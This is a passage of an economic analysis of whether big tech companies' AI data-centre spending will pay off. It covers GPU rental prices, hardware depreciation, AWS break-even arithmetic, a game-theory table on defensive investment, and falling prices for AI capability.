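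If AI hardware has to be replaced every three years, much of the companies' spending only maintains what they have. Brightman calculates that only about $215 billion of an estimated $650 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 would then add to the companies' capital. Limited electricity makes the problem worse because it gives companies a reason to replace chips that may still work. If a 50-megawatt data centre already uses all its power and a new chip does twice as much work per watt, replacing every chip doubles the computing without any extra electricity.

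The weakest part of Brightman's calculation is the rent of less than $1 an hour, which comes from the open market for short-term rentals. Brightman acknowledges in a note that large cloud companies were still charging $2 to $3 an hour at the end of 2025. Rents have risen since. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100 rent rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 in September, because companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips turned to older ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an October rent of $2.74 in transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53.

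These rents would turn the fourth year's loss into a profit. A chip rented 60% of the time is in use for 5,256 hours a year. If Brightman assumed a rent of about $1 an hour, a rent of $2.74 an hour would add about $9,100 a year, changing the $4,400 loss to a profit of about $4,700.

Rents for older chips depend on how scarce newer ones are, so higher rents don't settle how long the older chips will earn well. In September, Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour. If a B200 does three times the work of an H100, customers who could get either chip would pay no more than $2.25 for the H100, so about $1 of its $3.28 rent came from the shortage. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 by late November, which would make an H100 worth up to $3.17 on the same assumption. The value of old chips can therefore rise and fall with the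 price of new ones.

Tight credit may also be raising the rents for H100 chips. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose nearly 60% in a year while Nvidia's share price fell by almost half from its October high, and that some analysts attribute the rise in rents to scarcer credit. A company that cannot borrow to buy new chips may have to rent old ones. High rents would then reflect its lack of money as well as strong demand for AI.

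Brightman lists four conditions under which the spending could build lasting value: demand grows faster than hardware becomes obsolete, prices cover the full cost of computing, power becomes easier to get, and competition eases. Demand currently meets the first, and Anthropic's sales suggest that some AI users can now pay for their computing. There is little sign that competition is easing.

### The companies' case

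Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, accepts that data centres hurt cash flow at first but expects high returns later. Amazon starts paying for a data centre about two years before it can install servers, but can use the building for more than 30 years, long enough for five or six generations of servers. It buys the servers only a few months before they go into service, when it has a good idea of demand. Jassy said in July that servers and network equipment break even in a little under three years on average and last at least five or six. Customers sign contracts of at least five years for most of the AI capacity.

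If the cash arrives evenly and break-even takes 2.9 years, $100 billion of servers brings in about $34.5 billion a year. That is well above the amount required if the servers last five years ($26.4 billion a year) or six ($23.0 billion), but below the amount required if they last three ($40.2 billion). The margin is narrower if Jassy's break-even excludes the building. At Alphabet's mix of spending, $100 billion of servers needs about $67 billion of buildings and other long-lived equipment, which has to bring in $7.1 billion a year. That would leave $27.4 billion for the servers, barely enough if they last five years.

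The five-year contracts are the best answer to Brightman, because customers keep paying a fixed price even if market rents fall. But the contracts shift that risk to customers only as long as those customers can pay, and a few AI developers account for much of the cloud companies' backlog.

Amazon also points to how quickly it sells new capacity. It added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to its letter to shareholders. Capacity on older chips is selling well too. In October, Jassy reportedly said that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium chips cost more than it had in the first half of the year. He also said that AWS's long-term returns don't depend on scarcity, but rising prices for capacity on old chips are consistent with a shortage.

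Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, from a run rate of $184 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Andy Jassy's prediction*). The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of how much AWS needs to grow. If AWS receives 72% of Amazon's planned $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, the same share as in 2025, it will get $158 billion. Under the same assumptions as before, that investment has to yield $29 billion a year if servers last six years, $32 billion if they last five and $45 billion if they last three.

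| AWS growth in the following year | Added revenue | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $37bn | $22bn |
| 30% | $55bn | $33bn |
| 40% | $74bn | $44bn |

AWS revenue growth of 40% would be enough to earn back the spending if servers last five or six years, and almost enough if they last three. Growth of 20%, the rate AWS achieved in 2025, would not be enough in any of these cases. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, so growth has to stay high for that spending to pay off too. Another 40% in 2028 would add about $103 billion of revenue, which could support roughly $310 billion of AWS spending in 2027 if servers last five years.

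Outside estimates of the return are also favourable, although they depend on current prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that an AI data centre pays for itself in around a year at on-demand prices. Large customers negotiate lower prices, which probably explains much of the gap between this estimate and Jassy's three years. The economists also warn that uncertain demand and the need for frequent reinvestment could create risks for the economy over the medium term.

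Morgan Stanley estimates a return on invested capital of 31% for renting out AI chips and 46% for selling access to models on a company's own hardware, according to 李, in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*. The estimate for selling models implies about $39 billion of capital per gigawatt. If renting out chips requires the same capital, it earns about $12 billion after tax on revenue of $23 billion. A 30% fall in rents would cut the return to about 16%, and a 43% fall to 10%. H100 rents fell by more than 43% between 2024 and late 2025, so a 31% return leaves less room for error than it seems to.

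### Spending to avoid losing customers

Some of the spending is defensive. Brightman told Tully that Amazon needs AI to keep its cloud customers, Microsoft to protect Office from Google's rival products, Alphabet to protect Search and Meta to protect its advertising. He thinks each company is acting sensibly, but that together they may destroy their returns, as telecoms companies did when they all laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

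Two rivals that each earn $10 billion a year could face the choice below. The first number in each cell is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's, in billions of dollars a year. All the figures are invented.

| | B stands still | B invests in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stands still | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A invests in AI | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to invest. If B does not invest, A earns $12 billion by investing and $10 billion by not investing. If B invests, A earns $8 billion by investing and $5 billion by not investing. B faces the same choice, so each company earns more by investing, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies invest and both earn less than if neither had.

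AI has lowered Firm A's profit by $2 billion from its earlier level. But once Firm B has invested, Firm A earns $3 billion more by investing than by not investing. Comparing this year's profit with last year's would therefore make the investment look like a failure, even though it was Firm A's best choice.

AI spending can be justified by the losses it prevents in a company's existing business. Google Services earns about $157 billion a year at its recent pace. If Alphabet would have lost 10% of that without investing in AI, the investment saves it $15.7 billion a year. If servers last six years, that saving is enough to justify about $87 billion of investment, almost as much as Alphabet's entire capital expenditure in 2025. But nobody can observe a loss that was avoided, so managers could use this argument to defend almost any amount of spending. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* notes that defensive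 spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

The table also assumes that AI doesn't enlarge the market the two firms compete for. If AI brought in enough new customers to add $4 billion to the profit of each firm that invests, both would earn $12 billion when both invest, more than before. The cloud business looks more like this second case, because operating income at AWS and Google Cloud nearly doubled in a year. That growth also makes it hard to accept, at least for cloud, Brightman's claim that the companies lose more money on AI as they add computing power. Search may be closer to the original table, since Google has to pay for AI answers whether or not they bring in more advertising.

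### Falling prices for AI

The price of a given level of AI capability falls much faster than the rent of a chip. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that the price of using AI, adjusted for quality, fell by about 70% a year. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Most of the fall came from new models that offered more for the money, not from price cuts on existing ones.

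Suppose an old chip brings in $10,000 a year by answering requests. If the price of answers of the same quality falls by 70%, the same work brings in $3,000. But if better software or a more efficient model lets the chip answer four times as many requests, and customers want that many, it brings in $12,000. The owner therefore loses if the price fell because rivals have better chips, which the old chip cannot match, but can benefit if it fell because models became more efficient.

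H100 rents rose during 2026 while the price of AI capability kept falling, so demand and efficiency gains have evidently outweighed the effect of newer chips on H100 rents so far. That could change if demand grew more slowly.

A five-year rental contract protects the owner of the chips from falling prices for five years. A cloud company that sells access to models by the token has less protection, because its customers can switch to a cheaper or better model immediately. This business is becoming more important. Running models for users now brings in more than half of AWS's AI revenue, according to 鲍.

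Companies that develop models also face the cost of replacing them. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model on the OpenRouter marketplace lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% of it within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. The median leading model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than at the start, because the market had grown about twelvefold, but its developer would have needed new models to keep up with that growth. Large companies probably change models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who switch unusually easily.

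Alphabet and Meta bear this cost directly because they develop their own leading models. AWS is less exposed because it also rents computing to developers and sells models from several of them. Jassy expects six to eight models of similar quality to compete within two or three years. That would help a company that sells all of them but make it harder for any one developer to charge enough to recover the cost of its model.
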